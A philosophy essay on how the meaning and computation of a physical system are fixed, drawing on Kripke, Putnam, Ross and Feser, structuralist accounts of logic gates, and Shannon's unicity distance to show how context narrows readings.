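The first row applies in the actual world, so "cat" stands for cherries. Yet the sentence is true in exactly the cases where we would ordinarily call it true.

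First-order logic allows us to generalise about objects but not about sets of objects. If a first-order theory has an infinite model, it also has models with a different structure. To construct one for arithmetic, we can take all the truths of arithmetic that first-order logic can express, then add a new name, c, and the sentences "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1" and so on without end. Any finite selection of these sentences is true of the ordinary numbers, because we can let c be a large enough number. According to the compactness theorem, a set of sentences has a model if every finite selection from it has one, so there is a model of arithmetic in which c is greater than every ordinary number. Nobody intends this model when they talk about numbers, but all of their first-order theory is true of it. A stronger logic that generalises over all sets of numbers would exclude it,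 but Putnam asked what makes the phrase "all sets" refer to all sets.

Putnam gave a similar reply to anyone who proposed a further condition on the correct reading. Suppose we say that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam called such additions "just more theory". We can reinterpret the word "cause" along with the others, so that the enlarged theory is still true on the unintended reading. He was arguing against a view about how language relates to the world, but if he was right, nothing Alice could add to her thoughts would settle what they were about.

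Lewis answered in 1984 that a condition can restrict which readings are correct even if nobody states it. The condition is that "cat" must stand for things that really are connected with the word in a certain way, not that our sentence about the connection must come out true. If cats cause Alice to say "cat" and cherries don't, the cherry reading fails the condition, no matter how someone reinterprets the word "cause".

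Lewis was right about this, and his reply removes Putnam's reason for thinking that every condition must fail. It doesn't establish which condition is correct or why that one should matter. Causes also give limited help with arithmetic, because numbers don't cause anything. Alice's dealings with apples may help instead. On the slide-rule reading, her "3" means eight, although she hands over three apples when she says it. If connections like these restrict what Alice means without her having to describe them, they could also restrict how a robot's symbols can be read.

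### Ross's argument that thought is not wholly physical

The philosopher James Ross thought that Kripke had drawn the wrong conclusion from a good argument. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Formal thinking, as in logic and mathematics, is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. Therefore formal thinking is not wholly a physical process.

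A process is determinate in this sense if it carries out one "pure function", such as addition, and no function incompatible with it. Ross held that this must be true of every case of adding. Someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 for 22 and 22, and the right sum for any other pair. This holds even though most numbers are too long for anyone to think about and people sometimes make mistakes.

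For the second premise, Ross relied on functions like quus. One of his examples agrees with addition for the next 10^40 years and gives a result too large by 1 after that. No machine will last long enough to show which of the two it computes. More outputs would not help, he argued, since the machine can't do everything it might have done as well as everything it does. Kripke's sceptic would say there is no fact about whether the machine adds, but Ross said there is a fact, and that the machine doesn't add. It "adds the way puppets walk", he wrote. He reasoned that adding requires excluding quadding, and nothing in the machine excludes it.

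He compared this with doors, which are never perfectly rectangular. The comparison is misleading for digital devices. Once we group the voltages into high and low, a working gate exactly matches the truth table for AND, but it also exactly matches the table for OR. Ross noted that his point was not about imprecision, because the incompatible functions are all equally ideal.

He gave two reasons for the first premise. First, a valid form of reasoning, such as "if p then q; p; therefore q", never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. He argued that if our reasoning were indeterminate between this form and invalid ones, the difference between valid and invalid reasoning would disappear. Second, he argued that nobody can coherently say that people only simulate addition, because saying so requires a definite idea of the addition they supposedly fail to do, and having that idea is already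 determinate thinking.

Feser, a philosopher who defends Ross, adds that science depends on mathematics and logic. Anyone who appeals to science to deny that thought is determinate therefore undermines their own evidence. They also can't offer a valid argument for the denial if no human reasoning is determinately valid.

These are strong reasons to think that we mean something by our words, but weaker reasons to think that we exclude every possible rival meaning. A form of inference could match modus ponens except when a premise is more than a billion words long. Alice argues that if it is raining the streets are wet, that it is raining, and that the streets are therefore wet. Her premises guarantee her conclusion whichever form she is following. Ross accepted that any valid argument is also an instance of many invalid forms, but insisted that it must determinately be an instance of a valid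 one. Alice's argument meets that requirement regardless of what she would do with premises too long for her to read.

A claim can be true even if nobody can coherently make it. Anyone who says "Nobody is speaking" aloud refutes themselves, but there are times when nobody is speaking. Scepticism about meaning might likewise be correct even if the sceptic cannot coherently state it. Feser would reply that the comparison fails because we understand what silence would be like, whereas the absence of all determinate thought makes no sense. He may be right, but showing this takes more than pointing out that the sceptic's statement is self-defeating.

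### Dillard's objections and Feser's replies

The philosopher Peter Dillard has attacked both premises. In *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011), he concluded that neither Ross nor the philosopher Peter Geach had shown thinking to be immaterial. According to Feser, Dillard argued that Kripke's examples show at most that we can't tell from the physical evidence which function someone is following, and that there may still be a physical fact about it. Feser answers that Kripke explicitly denied this by saying that even an omniscient God could not find such a fact, but this answer settles only what Kripke claimed, not whether he was right.

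Dillard returned to the point in 2014 with an example from biology. In mitosis, a cell divides so that each new nucleus has an exact copy of the chromosomes. In "schmitosis", the copies are exact for a very large number of divisions and entirely different after that. Every division biologists have observed fits both descriptions. We don't conclude from this that there is no fact about which process cells undergo, or that mitosis is immaterial. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, replies that the example is irrelevant because mitosis doesn't mean anything.

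Feser is right that there is a difference, since a dividing cell doesn't represent a number and get it wrong. But Dillard's example shows that a physical process isn't indeterminate just because its behavior so far fits two descriptions. Ross needs a further reason to think that no physical fact could settle what a process would do, or what it ought to do. The argument about what it ought to do is the better of the two, but it succeeds only if nothing physical can supply a standard of correctness.

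Dillard also pointed out that engineers distinguish AND gates from OR gates. Feser replies that a circuit counts as one or the other, or as a broken version of either, only because of its designer's intentions. The philosopher Brian Leftow suggested that a brain's physical surroundings might fix a meaning that the brain alone can't. Feser treats the brain and its surroundings as one large machine and says we can still ask whether its next output is an addition or a malfunction. In both replies he assumes that only a mind can set the standard for a malfunction. He would have to show that nothing in a creature's history or way of life could set it.

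Dillard's first article also considered accepting the sceptical solution, or a similar view of Quine's. On Quine's view, we can treat people as meaning what we mean as long as their remarks don't puzzle us. Feser objects that valid arguments often do puzzle people. Beginners find it bizarre to infer, validly, that the sky is blue from "Either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue" and "It is not true that 2 + 2 = 5". They may also accept an invalid argument, such as "If it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; so it is raining." This is a good objection to using puzzlement as a test of validity, but a follower of Quine could reply that it was meant to test whether two people use words in the same way, not whether an argument is valid. Dillard's 2014 article similarly argues that whether one sentence of a formal language follows from others has nothing to do with human thinking. Feser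 replies that the question is whether people's thoughts ever conform to those logical relations.

Another objection is that Ross may have confused the properties of a thought with those of what it is about. The philosopher Robert Pasnau called this the content fallacy when he criticised a similar argument by Thomas Aquinas. A thought about a red car isn't red, and a thought about a determinate function might likewise not be determinate. Feser answers that Ross argued separately that the thought is determinate, rather than inferring this from the function, and then argued that nothing material could be. This clears Ross of the fallacy, but it leaves his case entirely dependent on his arguments about self-defeat.

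### Why thought would escape the sceptic

Kripke had considered the idea that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state of mind, and Feser accepts it. He uses an old distinction between two kinds of sign to explain why such a state would not need an interpretation. Smoke is a sign of fire and a striped pole is a sign of a barber's shop, but each also has properties of its own and could have meant something else or nothing. Feser holds that a concept is the other kind of sign, which has no nature apart from what it means. The sceptic can ask what a word or an image stands for because it is separate from its meaning, so the question doesn't arise for a concept. On this view, a pattern of brain activity would be like the pole, because we could describe it completely without mentioning a meaning.

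Feser argues that there must be signs of this kind, because if every sign needed another sign to interpret it, the series would never end. But the series could end in something that isn't a sign. Wittgenstein wrote that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation and that shows itself in what people do. Alice may end the series by handing over three apples, without consulting a further thought.

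Feser (2016) draws on Aristotle and Aquinas to explain how a thought gets its one object. On this view, a thing is a triangle because its matter has a certain form. When someone judges that it is a triangle, their mind takes on the same form without the matter, so the thought is about triangles without being one. The account therefore needs no causal link between thoughts and triangles. But it helps only those who already accept that a mind and a material object can share a form, and it doesn't explain how taking on a form rules out quus.

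Feser also repeats the philosopher John Haldane's argument against causal theories of meaning. The concepts of a three-angled figure and a three-sided figure differ, but every triangle is both, so anything that causes us to think of one also presents us with the other. A computationalist can reply that a system might count corners in one case and sides in the other, and that a computational theory can describe this difference in steps even though the figures are the same.

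### What each outcome would cost

Someone who thinks that both people and machines can have determinate meanings must find a physical fact that answers Kripke's sceptic. Alice's method of adding and her dealings with apples would be part of the answer, but it would also need a standard by which some of her sums are mistakes. They might also have to accept less determinacy than Ross wanted. Perhaps nothing settles what Alice would mean in cases no human could reach, though this would hardly matter to her or her customers.

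If neither people nor machines have determinate meanings, opponents of computationalism lose the contrast they rely on. But computationalists would not be much better off. If they identify the computation that makes a mind by the numerical function it computes, and no fact settles which function a brain computes, then no fact settles whether the brain has a mind. They could instead identify the computation by the pattern of causes in the brain, but they would still have to explain how people can reason and argue when nothing makes it true that they mean one thing by their words.

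The remaining possibility, which the arguments against computationalism require, is that only minds are determinate. Those who accept it can keep the ordinary belief that Alice means addition, but they must say how an immaterial act of thought is related to her brain. Dillard objected that Ross separates thinking from behaviour so completely that we could never know what anyone else means. Feser replies that other minds are a problem for every theory. He also says that thinking normally requires mental images, which are bodily, so we should expect brain damage to interfere with it. This explains why an injury might stop Alice from adding, but not how her teacher could tell that she had learned to add and not to quadd, given that no behaviour or brain state could determine which she had learned.

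Ross and Feser argue most effectively against the view that nobody means anything. To exclude the view that people and machines can both mean something, they rely on Kripke's claim that no physical fact could set a standard of correctness. Kripke's sceptic made the same claim about mental facts, but Feser exempts concepts because he says they are meanings by nature. A physicalist who said this about a brain state would have to explain how something with a chemical description could have its meaning by nature. Feser, who says it about concepts, has to explain what a state with no chemical description is.

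## The reply that relabelling does not create a second computation

The box-and-user dilemma begins with the claim that Alice and Bob find two different computations in one box. Some philosophers reject this claim. They agree that x + y and x + y + 1 are different functions of numbers, but say the box carries out only one computation, which Alice and Bob describe in different terms. If they are right, nobody has to single out the box's computation or a brain's.

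### A description without labels

The gate that can be read as AND or OR shows what the single computation might be. Each of its wires has two states, and one of these states appears on the output only when both inputs are in it. This description doesn't name the states, so it is correct whether we read the gate as AND or as OR. The two truth tables are isomorphic, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout turns either table into the other.

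Tucker, in *Miscomputing Individualistically*, calls the two assignments "mere notational variants of the same computation". *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024) quotes a similar remark by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, that relabelling "does not alter how the system works or what it's capable of". Shagrir lists Piccinini and Colin Klein among the philosophers who deny that an interpretation function is part of a computational theory. Egan does not go as far. In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she includes the mathematical values but calls other content a "gloss".

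On this view, the 4,608 functions that come from relabelling the individual switches and lamps of Alice's box, or from reordering its digits, all describe the same computation.

Miłkowski objected to Tucker that a gate's neighbours might show that it is really an OR gate, for example if it combined with a NOT gate to compute "if p then q" and this made sense of the rest of the circuit. Tucker replied that this is only a way of finding out about the gate. We may learn who is in a room by looking at faces, but it doesn't follow that a person's identity consists in having a certain face. Miłkowski's example also has a simpler problem. If we exchange "true" and "false" throughout the circuit, the same two gates compute "q and not p", so the neighbours help only if something has already fixed their labels.

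### Labels and causal organisation

Kanai replies that consciousness depends on causal organisation, not on labels. Bishop and Nasuto criticise this reply, and *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) develops it. The paper distinguishes interpretation, which an observer supplies, from implementation, which is a fact about the system.

They set two conditions for any computational property that could matter to consciousness. First, it must stay the same under every renaming that leaves the system's dynamics unchanged, just as a triangle keeps its angles when we swap the x- and y-axes. Second, it must belong to an organisation of parts that affect one another, and this organisation must show in how the system responds when someone changes one of the parts.

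Suppose a second box stores the sixteen correct lamp patterns in a list and looks up the right one. Alice could use it for addition just as easily. But if we forced an internal wire in each box into the wrong state, the two boxes would go wrong in different ways. Ma and Kanai would therefore distinguish the boxes, although they would not distinguish Alice's reading of the first box from Bob's. A computation in their sense is not the same as a function from inputs to outputs.

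Lerchner argues that we already label something when we identify it as a state of a system. His example is a changing voltage that one person could read as Beethoven's Fifth and another as stock-market prices. Ma and Kanai reply that a claim about a device's causal organisation can be wrong about the device in a way that a label can't. We can test the claim that the left lamp controls the right one by unscrewing the left bulb and seeing what happens, but no such test could show that "lit" means zero.

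This reply is a good answer to the claim that every description of a system is equally arbitrary. It doesn't refute Horsman and colleagues, who define computing as the use of a physical system to represent an abstract process. Ma and Kanai say only that other definitions are possible. A computationalist can accept that, because the view that minds depend on causal organisation doesn't require everyone to call that organisation a computation.

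### Telling gates apart by their voltages

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, identifies computations by physical structure alone. He compares two gates:

| Inputs | First gate | Second gate |
|---|---|---|
| both at 0 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts |
| one at 0 volts, the other at 5 volts | 0 volts | 5 volts |
| both at 5 volts | 5 volts | 5 volts |

Until someone decides what the voltages mean, we can't say which gate is AND and which is OR. But anyone can tell them apart by applying 0 volts to one input and 5 volts to the other. Dewhurst concludes that what a gate computes is settled before its logical function is. We can tell which kinds of gate a machine contains from its physical structure, and an assignment of truth values then makes one kind AND and the other OR.

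This account has a serious drawback. Dewhurst considers two adders, one whose parts distinguish three ranges of voltage and one whose parts distinguish only two. We could use either to add the same numbers, but on his account they share an algorithm and carry out different computations. He also admits that, taken to its extreme, his argument might imply that no two physical systems ever carry out the same computation, since they will always differ physically in some way. An electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one, for example, would not count as carrying out the same computation. Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, try to keep the mechanistic approach without accepting this result.

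### Whether only the physics is left

HalfManHalfWit anticipated the single-computation reply in *Downloading Your Consciousness Just Before Death*, arguing that if we ignore everything that distinguishes Alice's function from Bob's, we are left with flipped switches and blinking lights. A computation would then be just a series of physical states, and computationalism would become the identity theory. One opponent welcomed this conclusion. HalfManHalfWit replied that computationalism would then face the old objection to the identity theory, that one mental state could occur in different materials.

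The objection succeeds against anyone who identifies a computation with particular voltages. But the description of the gate in terms of two unnamed states doesn't mention voltages. Suppose a plumber builds a gate from pipes and valves, and its output pressure is high only when both input pressures are high. This gate also has two states, one of which appears on the output only when both inputs are in it. The two gates share a causal structure but no material, so the structure can't be identical to either material. A computationalist who identifies pain with a much more complicated causal structure can say that octopuses and robots could feel pain too.

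However, the plumber could also build a gate whose output pressure is low only when both input pressures are low. This gate fits the same description, with low pressure as the special state. If nothing determines whether high voltage corresponds to high or low pressure, both hydraulic gates have the same structure as the electrical one, and therefore as each other. Anyone who wants computations to be independent of their material must treat the two gates, considered in isolation, as the same kind of component.

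If two gates are part of one machine, we can still distinguish them, because their special states differ. Dewhurst accepts something similar when he says that his two gates perhaps don't differ computationally in isolation. He can't both distinguish single gates by their voltages and let different materials share a computation.

### Newman's objection to pure structure

In 1928 Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's theory that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection of things has every structure that its size allows, if we allow any relation between them. So if we know only that some relation gives the things a particular structure, we know little more than how many there are.

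Alice's box has sixteen switch settings and eight lamp patterns. We could write a list that assigns a pattern to each setting the way the function "the larger of x and y" assigns numbers to pairs. The list defines a relation between settings and patterns, so some relation in the box has the structure of that function. But the lamps don't light up according to the list, and the existence of such a relation shows only that the box has enough settings and patterns.

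HalfManHalfWit argued that if we treat Alice's and Bob's functions as one computation, we could translate the inputs and outputs to turn any function into any other with the same possible inputs and outputs, and a computation would then not determine which inputs lead to which outputs. But relabelling can't turn any function into any other. It replaces each old name with exactly one new name, so it can't change how many switch settings share a lamp pattern, and no codebook could make the box report the larger of two numbers.

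A less restricted translation could replace each pair of numbers with the larger one and 0. The box would then add these and give the right answer, but the translator would have done all the comparing.

Newman's argument does show that structuralists must say which relation they mean. The natural choice is causation, since the setting of the switches causes the lamps to light according to one table and not others. If they choose it, their theory is no longer about structure alone, because "causes" is not a purely structural term. Computationalists can accept this because they never promised to define causation by structure.

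Anyone who gives this reply must also say what the parts of the system are. Stoica's theorem about re-reading computers helps to show why. In the programs it covers, each possible input produces a separate history of states of the whole system. If the clock runs for the same number of steps, these histories have the same form whether the program adds, multiplies or leaves its input alone. If only the causal relations between whole states mattered, these programs would all have the same structure, determined entirely by the number and length of their histories. Chalmers's requirement that a computation have separate, interacting parts makes it possible to distinguish the programs.

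### Whether 0 and 1 become the same digit

Doherty (2021), in *Computational Individuation*, argues that a purely structural theory leads to an absurd result. By a digit she means a physical state considered only in respect of what matters to the computation. Her argument is roughly as follows:

1. If structure doesn't determine whether a gate is AND or OR, it doesn't determine which of the gate's digits is 0 and which is 1.
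2. We can therefore exchange the two digits without changing the structure, so they have the same structural role.
3. On a purely structural theory, digits with the same structural role are the same digit.
4. Therefore 0 = 1, and a binary computer has only one digit.

To prove the second step, she uses the function that swaps 0 and 1. This function leaves NOT unchanged and exchanges AND with OR, because AND and OR are duals.

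But the exchange preserves a machine's structure only if its gates can change places as well. In a single gate, one digit appears on the output for three of the four pairs of inputs, and the other for only one. Similarly, the left lamp of Alice's box is dark for ten settings of the switches and lit for six. The structure is enough to tell the digits apart, though not to determine which of them means "true", so Doherty's second step does not follow from her first.

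Some machines do have the symmetry she needs. If we exchange 0 volts and 5 volts in the table for Dewhurst's two gates, each gate behaves as the other did. A machine made of just these two gates, side by side, looks the same after we exchange both the voltages and the gates. Doherty considers a fully symmetrical system of this kind when she criticises another structural theory, which groups voltages by how a device responds to them.

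Doherty and Dewhurst (2022), in *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation*, offer a defence that also covers such machines. They compare the two digits to the numbers i and −i, the two square roots of −1. If we replace i with −i throughout complex arithmetic, every correct sum or product remains correct. Yet i and −i are different numbers, because if they were equal, 2i would be 0.

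The defence draws on the mathematician David Hilbert, who wrote to Frege in 1899 that if a set of axioms contains no contradiction, the things it defines exist. If consistent axioms require two objects, then there are two, even if both have the same structural role. Doherty and Dewhurst therefore reject the principle that things with all the same properties must be one and the same thing. In the same way, the abstract description of a binary machine requires two digits, and a physical system with only one kind of state would fail to implement it.

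This answers the charge of absurdity, but it doesn't decide which digit is which. Doherty and Dewhurst think there is no fact about that and no need for one. An engineer who builds the machine can choose which gate to call AND. An engineer who takes apart someone else's machine can find out that it has two opposite kinds of gate, and on their view there is nothing more to find out.

### Where grouping remains open

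Even if relabelling physical states never creates a second computation, grouping them differently might. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf describe a circuit that moves a robotic arm. If both inputs are low, the output is low and the arm stays still. If both are high, the output is high and the arm moves furthest. Otherwise, the output is medium and the arm moves part of the way. Like Shagrir's circuit with three levels, it is an OR gate if we group medium with high and an AND gate if we group medium with low. The two descriptions ignore different physical differences, and renaming states can't translate one into the other.

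Piccinini answers that a system usually performs its "maximal task", the one that uses all the differences its parts respond to. On this view, the circuit computes a function with three values. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf doubt that systems always do this, even though building a system that doesn't may be wasteful. The rule also makes it hard to classify ordinary gates. A real gate's output voltage varies slightly with its input voltages, so the most detailed description would be a set of continuous curves instead of the table for AND.

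Dewhurst suggests that only differences the processing parts can detect are relevant, but one part may detect differences that another can't. Tucker describes a device in which one component distinguishes three voltage ranges and passes its output to another that distinguishes only voltages above and below 5 volts. He says the first component computes with three digits, although the whole device, an AND gate, computes with two.

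Piccinini asked Tucker how he would choose among the countless possible groupings without referring to what a device is for. Tucker replied that he used the same conditions as Piccinini but left out the purposes. He accepted that more things would then count as computing.

Ma and Kanai hope that a system's own dynamics will determine the right level of detail. One measure they mention is effective information. To calculate it for a circuit, we set the inputs to every possible combination equally often and work out how much we can learn from the output about which combination we chose. For the arm's circuit, effective information is about 0.99 bits under the description with three levels and about 0.81 bits under both the AND and OR descriptions. We can therefore use it to prefer three levels to two, but not to choose between AND and OR.

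No other measure that ignores labels could choose between them either. If we exchange low and high throughout the circuit, its table stays the same, but the AND grouping becomes the OR grouping. Ma and Kanai's first condition requires a property to survive such an exchange, so they must treat the two groupings alike. They could reject both in favour of the three-level description. But they concede that different measures may favour different levels, and that scientists must choose a system's boundaries, its possible states and the ways to intervene on it before applying any measure. Experiments can count against a bad choice and still leave more than one good one.

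### Computation relative to a labelling scheme

The philosopher André Curtis-Trudel gives a different reply. He accepts that the competing descriptions describe different computations, but says that each is true only relative to a labelling scheme, a way of regarding the system that the context specifies. The box computes only x + y relative to Alice's scheme, and only x + y + 1 relative to Bob's. The two descriptions don't conflict, just as the same pile can be counted as one deck or as fifty-two cards.

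Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, extends this approach to address the claim that every physical system implements every computation. He argues that even if the claim were true, implementation need not be trivial, because we ascribe computations relative to a particular scheme. A scheme can also specify how to group states, so this reply applies to the circuit with three levels too.

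This account plausibly explains how scientists can give useful computational explanations. It is less helpful to a computationalist about pain, because whether someone is in pain does not depend on how a scientist regards their brain. Computationalists would have to identify pain with something that stays the same under every suitable scheme, or find something about the person that makes one scheme correct.

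### Why Alice means addition

Alice and Bob mean different things even if their boxes carry out the same computation. Given the same order at their fruit stalls, Alice counts out three apples and Bob counts out four. The boxes can't explain this difference, because they are identical.

A structuralist can look for the explanation in the larger system that includes the person, the box and the apples. Relabelling the switches, the lamps or Alice's neurons doesn't change how many apples she hands over. So Alice's fruit stall and Bob's differ in causal structure, whether or not anyone interprets them. HalfManHalfWit's claim that adding the user leaves everything as open as before is therefore too strong.

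This explains a difference in what Alice and Bob do, but Kripke's sceptic also asks what Alice ought to do. Tucker separates these two questions. On his view, a device's internal structure determines what it computes, while its designer's intentions, its evolutionary history or its role in a larger system may determine what it should compute. If an injury made Alice answer 5 to 68 + 57, her brain's present causal structure would be one that produces that answer, so something other than that structure would have to make the answer a mistake.

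Dewhurst also separates computation from meaning. He argues that it would be circular for each to help determine the other, so he lets physical structure determine the computation first. But he accepts that meaning also requires non-computational factors, some of which may lie outside the system. On his view, carrying out the right computation would not be enough to give Alice a thought about the number three. Ma and Kanai's definition is broader, because it lets a system's causal relations to kinds of thing in its environment count as part of its structure. A computationalist who follows them could include Alice's dealings with apples in the computation itself.

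## How a user's task and context narrow the intended reading

Someone can accept that Alice and Bob find two different computations in one box and still think the puzzle is artificial. People rarely come across a box without a label, a manual or a job for it to do. On this view, a device has many readings only when we consider it apart from its use, and its context normally rules out all but one.

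### A machine that takes dictation

In *Downloading Your Consciousness Just Before Death*, one of HalfManHalfWit's opponents gave the example of a speech-to-text system that picks out words from a stream of sound, uses context to choose between words that sound alike, and prints correctly punctuated English. The opponent doubted that anyone could find another interpretation of this system. The opponent said that individual gates may have several readings, but the whole system may have exactly one. HalfManHalfWit replied that complexity only increases the number of readings, and that one could reinterpret a whole language without changing the relations between its sentences.

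The count for Alice's box showed that readings don't simply multiply, because connected parts have to agree. Suppose one part turns an input x into f(x) and sends it along a wire to another part, which turns it into g(f(x)). If we relabel the wire by some rule s, the first part computes s(f(x)). The second part must read the wire in the same way, so it undoes s before applying g. The whole still computes g(f(x)), regardless of how we relabel the inner wire.

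Connections can also rule out readings of a single part. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Rescorla, a machine that doubles the number of strokes on a tape. Textbooks use different conventions for writing numbers as strokes:

| Strokes for n as input | Strokes for n as output | What the machine computes |
|---|---|---|
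| n | n | 2n |
| n + 1 | n + 1 | 2n + 1 |
| n + 1 | n | 2n + 2 |

If we feed one such machine's output into another, four strokes on the tape between them must stand for the same number for both machines. The convention in the last row fails this test because four strokes mean 4 as an output and 3 as an input. The other two conventions pass, so connecting the machines rules out some readings but not all.

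HalfManHalfWit was right that we can still relabel a system as a whole. But if one rule changes the meanings of the spoken and written words together, the dictation machine still writes down whatever the speaker said, so the opponent could fairly say that its function hasn't changed. HalfManHalfWit's reply concerned a machine that holds conversations. A dictionary defines "dog" with words such as "furry" and "animal", which have their own entries. If we change what all these words stand for in a coordinated way, the connections between entries stay the same. Someone who spoke the language with the new meanings could then exchange the same sentences with the machine and think the conversation was about something else.

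Putnam's method of pairing each object with another always gives a second reading that keeps every true sentence true. But in that reading "dog" stands for whatever we have paired with each dog, a meaning no community is likely to need. HalfManHalfWit's imagined speaker has a sensible conversation on a different subject, which requires much more than a pairing of objects. Such double meanings are easy to arrange for a few sentences, but much harder for a whole language. So there are always other readings, as HalfManHalfWit said, but there may be only one that makes ordinary sense, as the opponent said.

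### How much text settles a cipher

Codebreakers have a measure of how much text they need to rule out all but one sensible reading. In a letter-substitution cipher, the key replaces each letter with another, always in the same way. There are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10^26. Picking one at random takes about 88.4 bits of information, where one bit is the result of a fair coin toss. *Revisiting the Unicity Distance through a Channel Transmission Perspective* (2024) calls a wrong key that still produces a meaningful text a spurious key. The number of spurious keys falls as the amount of text grows.

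Spurious keys disappear because English is redundant. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry about 4.7 bits. In English, "q" is nearly always followed by "u", some letters are rare, and most strings of letters aren't words. These patterns leave about 1.5 bits per letter and make the other 3.2 redundant. Only about one in 2^(3.2N) strings of N letters therefore reads as English, so the expected number of spurious keys is about 2^(88.4 − 3.2N).

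| Letters of text | Spurious keys to expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 10^17 |
| 20 | about 22 million |
| 28 | about 0.4 |
| 40 | about one in a trillion |

Many keys in the upper rows differ only in letters that the text doesn't contain, so there are fewer distinct readings than keys. The unicity distance is the text length at which the expected number reaches one. Pommerening calculates it in *Theoretical Security* as 88.4/3.2, or about 27.6 letters.

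The idea comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) assumed a lower redundancy, about 2.3 bits per letter, but allowed for the fact that a short text uses only part of the key, and arrived at about 27 letters. Experiments put the figure between 20 and 30. Shannon also worked letter by letter through a text in a simpler cipher, which shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. The text began with "creas", from the middle of "increases". After three letters, four of the 26 keys were still fairly probable. After four letters, two were, and the wrong one was more probable until the fifth letter eliminated it.

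None of this works if the key is random and as long as the message. Suppose a spy shifts each letter of a message by a different random amount and sends WPU. If the shifts were 3, 11 and 20, the message is TEA. If they were 7, 7 and 16, it is PIE. Every string of three letters has a key that fits, so the enemy learns only the message's length from the text. Shannon proved that this perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. His smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no", and two keys that assign the signs to them in opposite ways. A lamp is a cipher of this kind if the key determines whether "yes" is lit or dark.

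Even so, a long enough record can sometimes show how to read the lamp. Shannon analysed a language with two letters, one twice as common as the other. Suppose Alice's customers place mostly small orders, so that 0 comes up twice as often as 1 in the digits she enters, and each digit is independent of the rest. A stranger finds a record of 20 switch positions, 13 up and 7 down. This record is 2^(13 − 7) = 64 times as probable if "up" means 0 as if "up" means 1. If 0 and 1 were equally common, a record of any length would be equally probable under both readings.

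Context can therefore single out one reading, but only if something already limits both the keys and the messages. The same is true of Alice's box, where knowing the user's aim leaves a single reading only when the permitted readings are few and simple. Suppose we know that the user wants the sum of x and y. If the only open choice is which state of each switch and lamp means 1, one of the 128 readings remains. If the order of the digits is also open, four readings remain, which differ only in which of two interchangeable switches belongs to which number. If we allow codebooks, 27,648 combinations of a codebook for the switches and one for the lamps make the box add. One of them is Alice's own convention with the settings for 1 + 2 and 3 + 0 exchanged.

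We also have reason to distrust some of the stranger readings in this debate, because they need long codebooks. Shannon warned that people can read a solution into a text, as with the ciphers that some claimed to find in Shakespeare. He advised trusting a solution only if the text is considerably longer than the unicity distance. Stoica's re-readings fail this test badly. For a program with six input bits he allows at least 62! of them, and it takes about 284 bits to specify one. With so many possible keys, it is unsurprising that, for any other input, some re-reading turns the computer's state into the state that input would have produced.

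### What the codebreaker already knows

The codebreaker's solution is an English text, useful only to someone who can read English. If every English word had a second meaning, as in Putnam's argument, the words in the solution would too. Harnad made a similar point about people who decipher secret codes and ancient languages. They start with only unfamiliar signs, like the learner with the Chinese dictionary, yet they often succeed. He thought they could do so only because they already had a first language and experience of the world.

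A small amount of such knowledge can rule out many readings. *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified* gives the example of a hypothetical, detailed encyclopaedia in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. The encyclopaedia is almost useless until someone finds a short text in both Linear A and English. The short text contains far less information, but it limits the possible readings enough for people to decipher the encyclopaedia.

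We may also know too little about what the messages are likely to be. Shannon's example was an intercepted conversation between Martian invaders, for which any initial estimate of probabilities would be practically meaningless. He thought most real cases fell between this and a game with dice, and that only extreme errors in the estimates would make much difference. Neuroscientists are also somewhere in between, because they know a great deal about what animals need to do but less about what form the brain's "messages" take. They also already understand a language, so even when they succeed, their success doesn't explain how a brain could have a reading of its own.

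### What a program is for

A user's aim also limits how a symbol system is interpreted. In 1978 Fodor, following a suggestion by the philosopher Georges Rey, imagined two programs, one that simulates the Six Day War and one that plays chess. A machine goes through exactly the same steps whichever program it runs. Rapaport asks whether these are two algorithms or one. Someone who wants a game of chess will connect the machine to a board and read its outputs as moves, while a military historian will read them as troop movements.

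Fodor's case is less likely than it sounds. A detailed simulation of a war has to represent fuel, weather and supply lines, which would match something in a game of chess only by an extraordinary coincidence. As with a long ciphertext, each additional detail makes a second sensible reading harder to find. But some subjects do share a structure. Rapaport retells a story from the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who overheard some chemists puzzling over a molecule and thought they were discussing lattices, a topic in pure mathematics. He told them the solution, and it worked for the molecule. The chemists and de Bruijn could go on talking without discovering that they had different subjects in mind, so a rich context doesn't always leave only one reading.

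The computer scientist Robin Hill would count the chess program and the war program as different algorithms. In *What an Algorithm Is* (2016), Hill includes a goal and preconditions in the definition of an algorithm, along with more familiar properties such as being finite and requiring no judgment. In Rapaport's version of this definition, an algorithm is an instruction to do P in order to accomplish G, not just to do P. One of Hill's reasons is that people who might use a procedure need to know what it is for.

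Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, argues that a program can do without a purpose. When he first used a spreadsheet, he followed an assistant's instructions to enter numbers in two cells and then type and click in a third, without realising that he was adding. Similarly, an ant that picks up a dead ant when it is carrying none, and puts it down when it meets another, helps to build a graveyard without planning to. However, when his wife asked him to do the morning paperwork for her restaurant, he needed to know the reasons for her instructions. He attributed this to gaps in the instructions, and said he would not have needed the reasons if the algorithm had been complete.

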